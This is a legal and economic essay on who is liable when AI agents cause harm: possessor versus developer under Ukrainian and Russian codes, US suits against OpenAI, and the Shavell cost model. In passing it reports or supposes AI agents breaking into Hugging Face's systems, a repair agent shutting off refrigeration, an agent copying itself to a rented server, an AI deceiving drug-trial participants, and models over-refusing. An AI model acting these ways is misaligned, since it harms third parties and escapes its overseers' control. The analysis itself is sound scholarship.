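Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. It is seeking an injunction, not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

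California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state wants a court order, civil penalties and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

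Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian code governs this dispute. If one of them did, and the agents were a source of increased danger, OpenAI would almost certainly be the possessor. It had the rights to the model, and its staff set the task, started the agents and could switch off the computers. The staff would not be liable, just as an employed lorry driver is not.

Having lost control of the agents by the time of the break-in would not excuse OpenAI, because incomplete control is the reason for strict liability. The defence of unlawful seizure would not help, because no person took the agents from OpenAI. Nor could OpenAI call the agents' behaviour force majeure, since it came from inside the dangerous activity. The codes would therefore lead to much the same result as section 1714.46, although they do not mention AI.

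Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not need California's argument about foreseeability. It could probably recover the cost of investigating the breach and restoring its systems, but whether it could recover compensation for leaked information is unsettled in both countries. A demand for $100 million of computing power would not help unless Hugging Face could prove losses of that size. OpenAI might also try to reduce the compensation by arguing that Hugging Face had been grossly negligent about its own security.

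Even if liability falls on the developer, the victim has to identify the right company within its group. In a separate case about ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleged that one OpenAI company owned the model's intellectual property while another developed the product commercially and managed subscriptions. The company that ran the agents would be the natural possessor, but an outsider may not know which company that was.

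Finding a defendant would be even harder if an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid the rent from its own funds. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) raises this possibility, though nobody has yet documented such a case. A court could hold the last lawful possessor liable, since no thief has taken possession of the agent. But the victim would have nobody to sue if the agent's origin were unknown.

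### A business calls the model over the internet

Many businesses use a model that runs on the developer's computers. They send it instructions over the internet and receive text or commands in return. Suppose the software company whose repair agent switched off a dairy's refrigeration works this way. The company chose the agent's job, connected the agent to its customer's server and set the agent's permissions. The developer trained the model, keeps it running, and can change it overnight or cut off a business that uses it.

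The software company meets two parts of the Russian test, because its contract gave it authority and it was using the agent when the harm occurred. It is less clear whether the company actually possessed anything.

The dairy could compare the developer to the lessor in the Moscow loader case, which supplied the machine with its crew, because the software company told the agent what to do but did not run the model. In Russia the developer, as owner, would also have to prove that possession of the model had passed to the software company, which would be difficult while the model stayed on the developer's servers.

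The comparison is imperfect because a loader's driver works for the lessor and watches what the machine does, whereas no employee of the developer watches each repair. The software company could also give its agent binding instructions, like the lessee in the Latvian crane case. But the developer decides in training which instructions the model will refuse.

This case could depend on the Soviet dispute about whether the source is an object or an activity, which made little difference for a shed full of dynamite. Liability would fall on the developer if the source is the model, which the developer has, but on the software company if the source is the activity of repairing servers with an agent, since that company carries it on. The software company is probably the likelier defendant, especially in Ukraine, where the first paragraph of Article 1187 defines the source as an activity. A court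 could also find that the two companies caused the harm jointly and let the dairy claim the whole sum from either, although Ukraine's Supreme Court has read "jointly" narrowly.

American lawyers face a similar problem. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on who is liable for what agents do, and notes that both the developer and the user shape a model's behaviour. The OpenAI cases may not help much, since LASST describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer". Section 1714.46 denies the same defence to those who develop, modify or use AI, but does not say how liability is divided among them.

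### A business runs a downloaded model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers set during the model's training, so anyone can download and run it. Suppose the software company's repair agent used such a model on the company's own machines. The licence gives the company a lawful basis for using the model. The company also has actual control, since it can stop, retrain or disconnect the model, while the developer may not know this copy exists.

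The software company would therefore be the possessor, like a lessee who supplies the driver. The developer would owe nothing under Article 1187 or Article 1079, even if the fault that led to the accident was already in the model when it was published.

The company would probably still be liable if it broke the licence. If the licence banned using the model on industrial equipment, the company might no longer be a lawful possessor. But it would then resemble someone who had taken the source of increased danger unlawfully, and such a person is also liable.

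The answer is less certain if another business comes between the developer and the user. A specialist firm might fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job) and then run it for the software company. The dairy would still have to ask who controlled the agent. In a 2017 resolution that Michurin discusses, the European Parliament suggested that a robot's "trainer" should bear more responsibility the longer the training lasts. That would make the specialist firm liable for more of the harm if its training had changed the model substantially. But the length of training is only a rough guide, because brief fine-tuning can remove safeguards that took much longer to build.

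### A consumer uses a chatbot

A consumer who asks a chatbot questions has a contract with the company that runs it but very little control over it. The consumer is like a taxi passenger, who chooses the destination but does not possess the car. If the chatbot were a source of increased danger, which is doubtful for one that only gives advice, the company would be its possessor. The man who asked about painkillers and alcohol could then claim from the company as a victim, although the company might argue that he was grossly negligent to rely on the answer.

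The position changes if the consumer gives an assistant access to their accounts and devices. Suppose a woman lets an assistant manage her heating, and it turns off the boiler for the whole building in January. A neighbour's pipes freeze and burst. She chose what to connect, but the AI company ran the model, so the same doubt arises as with the software company. A court might be more reluctant to hold her liable because she had no practical way to test the assistant.

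Liability is easier to assign when the user misuses the system deliberately. Selivanova and Sarkisian would make a user liable for intentionally breaking the rules of use or using the system for an unlawful purpose. A woman who told the assistant to freeze her neighbour's pipes would be liable for her own intentional act, regardless of who possessed the AI. The company might still be liable to the neighbour as the AI's possessor, because a third person's deliberate act is not automatically a defence.

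| Arrangement | Lawful basis | Actual control | Who would probably pay | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own agents | The developer's rights to the model | The developer | The developer | Fairly certain |
| A business calls the model over the internet | The developer's rights and the business's contract | Shared | The business, perhaps together with the developer | Uncertain |
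| A business runs a downloaded model | The licence | The business | The business | Fairly certain, unless another firm fine-tunes or hosts the model |
| A consumer uses a chatbot | The developer's rights and the consumer's contract | Mostly the developer | The developer | Fairly certain for conversation, uncertain for an assistant with access to the consumer's accounts |

### A rule made for the users of machines

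A developer's liability depends on who runs its model, even if the design is the same. Suppose a model learned in training to ignore limits on its access. A hundred firms download it and ten have accidents. Each of the ten pays for its own accident, and the developer pays for none of them under strict liability for sources of increased danger, even if one change to the training would have prevented them all.

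This division of liability works better for cars than for AI. A driver chooses the speed and the route, and the owner decides when to replace the tyres. An AI developer makes many of the choices that matter most for safety, such as what the model learns and how thoroughly it is tested before release.

Izhaev and Kuteynikov object to applying Article 1079 to the owners of AI systems, whom they regard as little more than users. They argue that a system's safety depends much more on its developer, so making the owner pay does not encourage the developer to improve it. They also expect that businesses would hesitate to buy AI if they had to accept risks they could not control.

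They support their concern about developers with Widder and Nafus's interviews of 27 engineers and academics working on AI. Most thought that following their organisation's responsible AI guidelines was somebody else's job. The sample is small, and the interviews were not about liability, but they suggest that the people who build a model and those who adapt it can both leave safety work undone.

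The objection is convincing for faults that an owner cannot see, but a business can do more to prevent harm than the objection implies. The software company could have limited its agent's access or required a technician to approve each command. It could also have bought a safer model. Customers who do that put some pressure on developers, as the next section discusses. Exempting the user altogether would remove a reason to take these precautions.

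### Suing the developer over a defect

A victim may instead be able to hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. Article 1096 of the Russian Civil Code lets the victim claim compensation from either the seller or the manufacturer. Under Russian consumer law, the manufacturer is liable even if no one could have discovered the dangerous property with the scientific knowledge of the time, which rules out a defence that would be useful to AI developers.

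The limit to consumer purchases would rule out the dairy's claim. Selivanova and Sarkisian point out that most AI systems are made for commercial or other non-personal purposes. The neighbour with the burst pipes would have a better chance, since the woman used her assistant at home.

Ukraine's Article 1210 makes manufacturers of movable property liable for harm caused by its defects, and service providers liable for harm caused by defects in their services. Michurin would apply it to those who program AI or make products that contain it. A program built into a robot easily fits the wording on movable property. A model that customers only access over the internet looks more like a service, although the European Union's new product liability directive expressly counts software as a product.

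It can also be hard to define a defect in an AI model. A brake that fails is plainly defective, but a model that gives one wrong answer in a thousand may be as good as any model available. Selivanova and Sarkisian treat predictable errors of this kind as an ordinary business risk rather than force majeure. That rules out force majeure as a defence, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective.

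A missing warning may be easier to prove. Michurin would hold the manufacturer liable if its instructions failed to mention a property that later caused harm. This gives developers a good reason to tell users what they know. But a warning costs much less than retraining a model, so if a warning is enough to avoid liability, some developers may warn users about a fault instead of fixing it.

Product liability is already a common basis for suing chatbot companies in the United States. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges a design defect and a failure to warn. Such claims depend partly on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. George Mason University (2026) discusses this distinction in connection with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In 2025 the court in that case let product claims proceed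 where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

### Recourse and contracts

If a court holds the software company liable as possessor and the company pays the dairy 1.6 million roubles for the spoiled milk, it can try to recover the money from the developer under the ordinary recourse rules. It would have to show that the fault lay in the model and not, for instance, in the permissions the company itself had set. This may be difficult because the developer holds the training records and most of the test results.

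The contract may also cap the developer's liability. If the cap is the previous year's fees, say 100,000 roubles, the software company recovers at most that amount and bears the other 1.5 million itself. Russian law generally allows businesses to agree on such caps, but not for intentional breaches.

The cap doesn't bind the dairy, which never signed the contract. If the court instead decides that the developer was the possessor, the dairy can claim the full 1.6 million from it. But the same contract might contain an indemnity, a promise by the software company to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders. The developer would then pay the dairy and bill the software company.

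If the software company has indemnified the developer, it bears the loss whichever of the two the court treats as the possessor, as long as it can pay. If the software company goes bankrupt, the dairy goes unpaid unless the court treats the developer as a possessor, in which case the developer bears the loss.

Consumers are better protected because, according to Selivanova and Sarkisian, Russian consumer law overrides terms that limit a company's liability for AI it provides for personal use. A chatbot company therefore cannot use its user agreement to avoid fully compensating a consumer.

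### Should the developer or both parties be liable?

Izhaev and Kuteynikov would make the developer liable for high-risk systems instead of the possessor. If someone adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk product, strict liability could fall on the original model's developer or on whoever fine-tuned it, depending on the circumstances. According to Selivanova and Sarkisian, the most common view among Russian scholars is that developers should be strictly liable, by analogy with sources of increased danger. In the version they describe, the developer is not liable if outside interference or a user ignoring the instructions caused the harm.

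The advantage of holding the developer liable is that the developer can fix the design for every user at once. Liability would give it a reason to remove a fault that caused ten accidents at ten different firms. Victims would also avoid arguing about who controlled the agent, if courts kept the exceptions narrow.

The proposal fits open-weight models less well. Their developer can neither see how people use them nor withdraw a dangerous copy, and a user may have removed the safeguards. But the developer chose to publish the model knowing that it could not take it back. A fair rule might hold the developer liable for dangers present at publication but not for those that someone else added. The parties would then have to argue about which kind of danger caused the accident.

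The word "possessor" in the codes also makes it hard to hold every developer strictly liable. A judge can call a developer the possessor of a model that runs on its own servers, but would have to interpret the word very broadly to cover a copy on a stranger's computer. Strict liability for every developer would probably require a new statute.

The European Parliament took nearly the opposite approach in a 2020 resolution, which recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. An operator decides where a system is used and whom it might hurt. But as Izhaev and Kuteynikov point out, the operator may be unable to correct the model.

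Another possibility is to make whoever has the most control liable. Selivanova and Sarkisian support this principle but expect that it would usually be hard to establish who that was. They therefore propose joint liability for the people who maintain an AI system and those who use it, which resembles the rule in the CIS model law.

Under joint liability, the dairy could demand the whole 1.6 million from the developer. If the court then attributes a quarter of the responsibility to the model and three quarters to the software company's careless settings, the developer can recover 1.2 million from the software company. The dairy is paid in full even if that company has only 400,000 left, but the developer then bears 1.2 million instead of its share of 400,000.

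Developers would call joint liability unfair, since they would sometimes pay for their customers' carelessness. But someone has to bear the loss when the software company runs out of money, and the dairy had no say in the choice of model or settings. A developer can at least choose its customers, monitor them or require them to buy insurance. It has much less control over people who download an open-weight model, so joint liability is harder to justify in that case.

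Selivanova and Sarkisian would limit compensation under the rule to actual damage, because they fear that full compensation would hold back the AI industry. The dairy could then recover the value of its milk but not the profit on orders it had to cancel. Selivanova and Sarkisian also suggest that the state should pay part of the compensation, as Russian law provides for nuclear accidents. Under either change, developers and users would pay for less harm than they cause, so they would have less reason to prevent it.

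They also describe a scheme for general-purpose models in which the provider would be liable for defects in the model and the operator for poor configuration or missing precautions. This makes each party liable for what it can control, but it brings back the question of who was at fault, which strict liability is meant to spare the victim. A court could avoid that by holding both parties liable to the victim and using the division only to decide how much each pays in the end.

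Another proposal would reduce a developer's liability if it could document that it had followed certification and control procedures. This would reward developers for getting certified, but it would shift liability for hidden defects towards operators, and these are the faults that operators are least able to find.

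## How is strict liability supposed to raise spending on safety?

A developer that must pay for every accident has a financial reason to prevent some of them, but rarely all of them. Economists use a simple cost model to work out how many it has reason to prevent. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School helped to develop the model, and his *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the standard version.

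### The cost model

Suppose a firm spends x dollars on precautions, and an accident that does harm H happens with probability p(x). This probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the last. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A strictly liable firm pays both, like the fireworks factory in the example about Italian law, so the level of spending that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's.

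Suppose a developer runs AI agents that could cause an accident doing $20 billion of harm. It can choose among four levels of safety investment, which includes staff time and forgone sales as well as money. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Safety investment | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 2% | 400 | 450 |
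| 150 | 1% | 200 | 350 |
| 400 | 0.8% | 160 | 560 |

The developer spends $150 million. Going from $50 million to $150 million costs another $100 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, while the next step would cost another $250 million and prevent only $40 million of harm. The developer therefore accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, which means about a 40 per cent chance of at least one over fifty years. This is the best outcome in the model, but the model values deaths and injuries at whatever courts award for them. If the awards are too low, the developer will spend too little on safety.

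The developer bases its safety spending on the sum it expects to pay for an accident, which may be less than the harm. With these figures, it spends nothing on safety if it expects to pay less than $2.5 billion. It spends $50 million if it expects to pay between $2.5 billion and $10 billion, $150 million if it expects to pay between $10 billion and $125 billion, and $400 million if it expects to pay more than that.

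### The same developer under fault liability

Now suppose the developer pays damages only if it was careless, and the court treats any spending below $150 million as careless. If the developer spends $150 million, it owes no damages, so its total cost is $150 million. Spending only $50 million would raise that total to $450 million, including expected damages. It therefore spends $150 million, the same as under strict liability. The remaining $200 million of expected harm falls on the victims.

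This result depends on the court choosing the right standard. If the court requires only $50 million of safety spending, the developer spends $50 million and the chance of an accident stays at 2 per cent. If the court requires $400 million, the developer will find it cheaper to spend $150 million and pay for any accidents, which costs $350 million in all. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm and doesn't need to know what good AI safety work costs or how well it works.

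Fault liability can sometimes produce more care, however. Shavell notes that firms may spend more than the standard requires if they fear that a court will underestimate their precautions. Fault liability also sustains spending better when victims cannot recover all their losses. Suppose they could recover only $6 billion of the $20 billion. A strictly liable developer would cut its spending to $50 million. Under a fault standard of $150 million, it would still spend $150 million, because that is less than the $170 million it would face by spending $50 million and risking a claim.

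### How much of the activity goes ahead

The rules differ more in their effect on the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity a firm carries on. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules on the incentives they give to reduce accident losses. (Negligence is the usual English term for fault liability.)

Suppose the developer's agents earn it $250 million a year before safety and accident costs. Under fault liability it spends $150 million on safety and keeps $100 million, so it runs the service. Under strict liability its safety and accident costs total $350 million, so it would lose $100 million and has to shrink the service, redesign it or close it. If the $250 million is all the good the agents do, closing the service is the right decision, because even with the best precautions these costs exceed that good.

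A court could in principle find it careless to run such agents at all, but courts seldom ask such broad questions. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, by checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of system.

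Courts also cannot observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, an example might be how persistently engineers follow up an odd test result. Strict liability rewards such care without anyone having to prove it.

Strict liability affects both the amount of activity and the care taken, even if the developer passes its costs on to its customers. If it has ten million subscribers, strict liability adds $35 to each subscription and fault liability adds $15. People who don't think the service is worth the extra $20 will cancel, which reduces the activity. The developer still has a reason to be careful, because a rival that spent only $50 million on safety would have to add $45.

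Customers can also demand safety. In Shavell's model, if they know how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right care even without liability, because buyers count the risk as part of the price. If buyers know only the industry's average risk, a safer firm cannot charge more, so without liability no firm spends anything on care. Liability matters most for victims who are not customers of anyone involved, such as the dairy whose refrigeration an agent switched off, because they have no influence on how much care firms take.

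### Precautions that no court yet demands

Suppose one of the developer's engineers invents a monitoring tool that costs $30 million a year and would lower the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Under strict liability, the tool saves $60 million in expected damages, so the developer adopts it. Under fault liability, the developer already meets the standard and pays no damages, so the tool would save it nothing.

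A large part of Weil's case for strict liability, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that it encourages safety innovation more than negligence does. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so many of the most important precautions have still to be invented. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue also finds that strict liability can encourage more safety innovation than negligence, but only under certain conditions, and he reaches a different conclusion for AI that gives financial or legal advice.

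Fault liability isn't always tied to what the industry already does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about tugs that had no working radios to warn them of a storm. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but the court asked what was reasonable rather than what was common, and found the owner at fault. Radios were already on sale, however, and it is much harder for a court to blame a company for not doing research that might have failed.

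Even strict liability gives too little reward for research that others can copy. Suppose the monitoring tool would take $100 million to invent and would save each of five developers $60 million. Together they would save $300 million, but none of them would pay for the research alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these spillovers among the reasons AI companies may do too little safety research. Joint research or public funding would address the problem more directly than higher damages would.

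Badly designed strict liability could even penalize developers for installing safeguards. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld 2026) discusses an American rule under which a product malfunctions if it departs from its maker's manifest intent. A developer usually writes a safeguard as a goal, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however good the safeguard was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". The rule on sources of increased danger should avoid this problem, because the possessor is liable whether or not it installed a safeguard.

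A company also has to look for dangers before it can reduce them. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Under fault liability, an internal memo about a danger can show that the company knew of it and did too little. Strict liability weakens this reason not to look, because the company also pays for harm from dangers it didn't know about and can save money by finding them. It does less to reduce secrecy, because victims can still use test results as evidence against the company.

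### Harm that the developer does not expect to pay for

In the example, the developer spends $150 million only if it expects to pay more than half of the $20 billion. Several things could lead it to expect to pay less than that.

Nobody can sue over some kinds of harm. Weil mentions election interference, and a chain of events in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that. Other victims can sue, but their claims are too small to be worth pursuing. A person who lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit, even if the threat of one would have prevented the loss. If 60 per cent of the harm in the example were of these kinds, the developer would expect to pay $8 billion and would spend only $50 million on safety.

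Failure to prove what caused the harm has the same effect. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that outsiders cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence. Even under strict liability, victims would have to trace the harm to the developer's system. *Catastrophic Liability* predicts that this will be extremely difficult for systems that act on their own in many fields, unless developers document their work thoroughly. If victims could prove the cause of only one accident in three, the developer would expect to pay about $6.7 billion per accident on average, and would again spend $50 million on safety.

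Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If a firm pays after only a third of the accidents it causes, courts should award three times the harm. The Ukrainian and Russian codes base damages on the victim's loss, so awarding more would probably require a new statute. A presumption of causation like Estonia's would fit these codes better. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) points out that developers can design the records on which their liability will depend. The presumption would also deal with this problem, because a developer gains little from keeping vague logs if the court presumes causation whenever the logs are unclear.

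Delay also reduces the expected bill. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $20 billion payable in eight years is worth about $9.3 billion today, which is just low enough to cut the developer's spending to $50 million. Courts can offset this by adding interest to the award. They can do less about managers whose bonuses depend on this year's profits and who expect to leave before the judgment.

After the worst accidents, damages may go unpaid because the company, a working court or the people owed money no longer exist. (A later section covers companies that cannot pay for smaller accidents.) Weil proposes that courts charge for such risks in advance, by awarding extra damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance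 of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

Extra damages of $2 billion match a $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen and reach a court. If the chance of that was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million. By Shavell's reasoning, the extra damages should then be $20 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes come without earlier near misses, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. Courts would also have to estimate very small probabilities, and an estimate of 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent would cut the damages by nine tenths.

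Beyond some point, higher damages may stop increasing spending on safety. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that liability far above about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care. Trout offers this figure as an illustration, not as an estimate derived from data.

Competition can lead a developer to spend too little on safety even if it expects to pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose the extra $100 million of safety work also delays a release by two months, and the developer loses $300 million of profit to a rival. The work now costs the developer $400 million and saves it $200 million, so the developer skips it. Society would lose much less than $400 million from the delay, because the rival gains most of what the developer loses. Holding all developers equally liable would help only if it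 slowed them all down.

The model also assumes that the developer knows the true chance of an accident. A developer that believed an accident was only a quarter as likely as it really is would spend $50 million, the same as if it expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are the ones that underestimate the risks most.

### When developers and their customers share the cost

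*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer or deployer that bears no liability is likely to invest too little in prevention.

Dividing strict liability between the developer and the deployer creates a different problem. If a court always made the developer pay 40 per cent of the $20 billion and the deployer 60 per cent, the developer would expect to pay $8 billion and spend only $50 million on safety. Each company would pay the full cost of its own precautions but receive only part of the savings. Shavell finds that fault liability can do better, since a careless company pays for all the harm if the other was careful. He also finds that the problem disappears if the two act together. A developer and its customers have contracts, so they might agree on the right amount of safety and share the cost through the price.

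*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a market, in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each business over an access fee. Each business then decides how much safety training to add for its own use and, after that, how much to sell. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

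In the main version, only the businesses bear the cost of accidents. The developer still invests in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money, which lets the developer charge them more. But bargaining gives the developer only part of that saving, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The businesses generally each invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, partly to take sales from the others.

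In an appendix, the developer is liable as well. The result depends on whether the liability is new. If the law only moves existing liability from the businesses to the developer, safety investment and profits do not change. Suppose a travel agency pays an access fee of $30 per thousand conversations and expects accidents to cost it $10. If the law moves $4 of that cost to the developer, the fee rises to $34. The agency still pays $40 in total, and the developer still keeps $30 after paying for accidents. A safety improvement is worth as much to the two of them together as it was before.

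New liability for harm that neither side used to pay for has two effects. It raises the accident costs that safety training can reduce, which makes training more valuable. It also lowers profits, which shrinks the business and reduces the incentive to invest. In the model, investment rises or falls with the product of the industry's margin and the accident cost that training can reduce. If the margin is 0.50 and the reducible cost is 0.02, the product is 0.010. If new liability adds 0.01 to the reducible cost and takes 0.01 off the margin, the product rises to 0.0147 and investment rises. If it adds only 0.001 to the reducible cost and takes 0.05 off the margin, the product falls to about 0.0095 and investment falls. Liability therefore does most to raise investment when it covers accidents that developers know how to make rarer.

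This seems to make the last section's question, whether the developer or the deployer is the possessor, much less important. But Tsoy's model assumes that businesses know how safe the developer's AI is and can pay for the accidents they cause. If they cannot judge its safety, they will not pay more for a safer one, and the developer loses its reason to invest in safety. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that have little ability to test or fix the AI. Moving liability to the developer should then increase its spending on safety. It should also do so if the small company would have gone bankrupt, because the developer then faces claims that nobody would have paid. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophes, covering only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

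### Does strict liability discourage useful AI?

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the value it creates. Ketan Ramakrishnan regards this as a powerful general objection to strict liability, especially for models with as many uses as a computer. Suppose a medical chatbot earns its developer $30 million a year, gives patients another $200 million of benefits they do not pay for, and causes $50 million of harm even with proper care. Society gains $180 million overall. Under strict liability the developer loses $20 million and closes the service, while under fault liability it would keep the service running.

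Ramakrishnan expects the effect to reach small design choices as well, such as how readily a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often. It might also sell only to businesses, because some consumers have mental health problems. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

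Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $20 million would keep the medical chatbot running, and the developer would still pay for the $50 million of harm and want to reduce it. Excusing the harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it gives the most to the companies that do the most damage. Weil adds that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will invest in it even when developers bear the risks.

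The reply works well for whole services if the government actually pays the subsidy. It works less well for the question about medicine doses, because no agency could set a subsidy for every kind of answer a model might give. The economic models are inconclusive. Langlais and Li (2026) study a monopolist developing autonomous robots and find that extensive strict liability is never the best of the regimes they compare. But they rank the regimes by how many robots the company sells and how autonomous the robots are, and increasing either does not necessarily improve safety.

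Some of Ramakrishnan's examples would matter less under the Ukrainian and Russian codes. The fault rule would probably apply to the question about doses. If a university carelessly retrained its own copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, the university, not the original developer, would be liable as possessor. Ramakrishnan is also less opposed to strict liability when a model clearly malfunctions. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime, Ramakrishnan would let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. An agent that breaks into another company's computers would be an obvious candidate.

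## Did strict liability make other industries safer?

The cost model predicts that companies take more care when they have to pay for accidents, but not how much more. Much of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from American studies of factories, mines, oil tankers and medical devices. None of these studies tests strict liability perfectly, and several measure a change in something else, such as the number of lawsuits.

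A fall in accidents also doesn't prove that anyone built something safer. Suppose tankers make 1,000 voyages a year to a country's ports and cause ten spills, and the country then raises liability. If owners fit better equipment, 1,000 voyages might cause only six spills. If they instead cut voyages to 600 without making them safer, there will also be about six spills. Or the richest and most careful owners might stop serving the country because they have the most to lose. If owners with older ships replace them, 1,000 voyages might cause twelve spills. A count of spills is therefore not enough to distinguish safer design, less activity and exit from the market.

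### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is the closest test, because it replaced liability for negligence with payment regardless of fault. In the early 1900s, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states made employers pay for nearly all injuries at work.

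Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that before workers' compensation laws, the family of a worker killed on the job could expect to receive about half a year's earnings on average. Under the new laws, families in most states received about two to eight years' earnings. Injured workers got at most two thirds of their lost wages, less than the full compensation that the Ukrainian and Russian codes require.

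Fishback and Kantor review several studies of workplace deaths. Chelius compared deaths from machinery in 26 states from 1900 to 1940, allowing for differences in safety regulation, and found that death rates fell where states adopted workers' compensation. Buffum later reanalysed the same data with more control variables, and some versions showed a smaller fall that could have been due to chance.

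Coal miners died at a higher rate under workers' compensation. Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that the death rate was 28 per cent higher with workers' compensation, after controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. This amounts to about one extra death a year for every 690 full-time miners. Buffum found a 19 per cent increase in a slightly different sample. Better reporting of deaths may explain part of the rise.

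Fishback and Kantor think the difference depends on who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards around blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours. A mine foreman needed a whole day to visit sixty men, who worked alone in distant parts of the mine. Miners were paid by the ton, so they lost income whenever they stopped loading coal to prop up the roof. More of them risked skipping the props once the new rule guaranteed some compensation for injuries, because under the old rule a miner hurt that way would probably have received little or nothing. Mine owners did add safety training and first-aid teams, but compensating miners for the extra roof falls cost less than hiring enough supervisors to prevent them.

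The miner is more like the software company that set the AI agent's permissions than the dairy whose refrigeration the agent switched off, because the dairy had no part in running the agent. If the developer always paid for accidents, the software company might give its agents wider access to save time.

More recent studies also suggest that employers respond to the cost of accidents. Viscusi (1989), working with Michael Moore, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation. Their estimates imply that American workplace death rates would have been more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. This is a large extrapolation, since it uses differences in benefits to predict what would happen if there were no benefits. Most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries where benefits are higher, perhaps because workers report more of them or take less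 care when the likely injury is minor.

Cutting workers' compensation benefits does not seem to undo the safety gains from raising them. *Asymmetric Effects on Fatality Rates of Changes in Workers' Compensation Laws* (Gentry and Viscusi, 2019) found that death rates fell significantly when American states made their laws more generous, but did not rise significantly when states made them less generous. Employers who have already bought safer machinery have little reason to remove it. Similarly, an AI developer might keep using safety research it has already paid for, but monitoring and testing cost money every year, and the developer could cut them as soon as its liability fell.

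### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaskan waters. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the limits on shipowners' liability, with no limit in cases of gross negligence, and required all tankers and oil barges in US waters to have double hulls by 2015. Shipowners were already liable for spills before the Act, so its effects mainly show how they responded to higher potential liability.

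Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used Coast Guard records from 1976 to 2004 to compare spills from tankers and barges in US waters before and after the Oil Pollution Act took effect in 1991. They adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of the world's tankers, and the price of oil. Spills of more than 10,000 gallons were about 63 per cent less frequent after the Act. For all spills above 1,000 gallons, their estimates imply a fall of about 45 per cent. Because they adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, a drop in shipping is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

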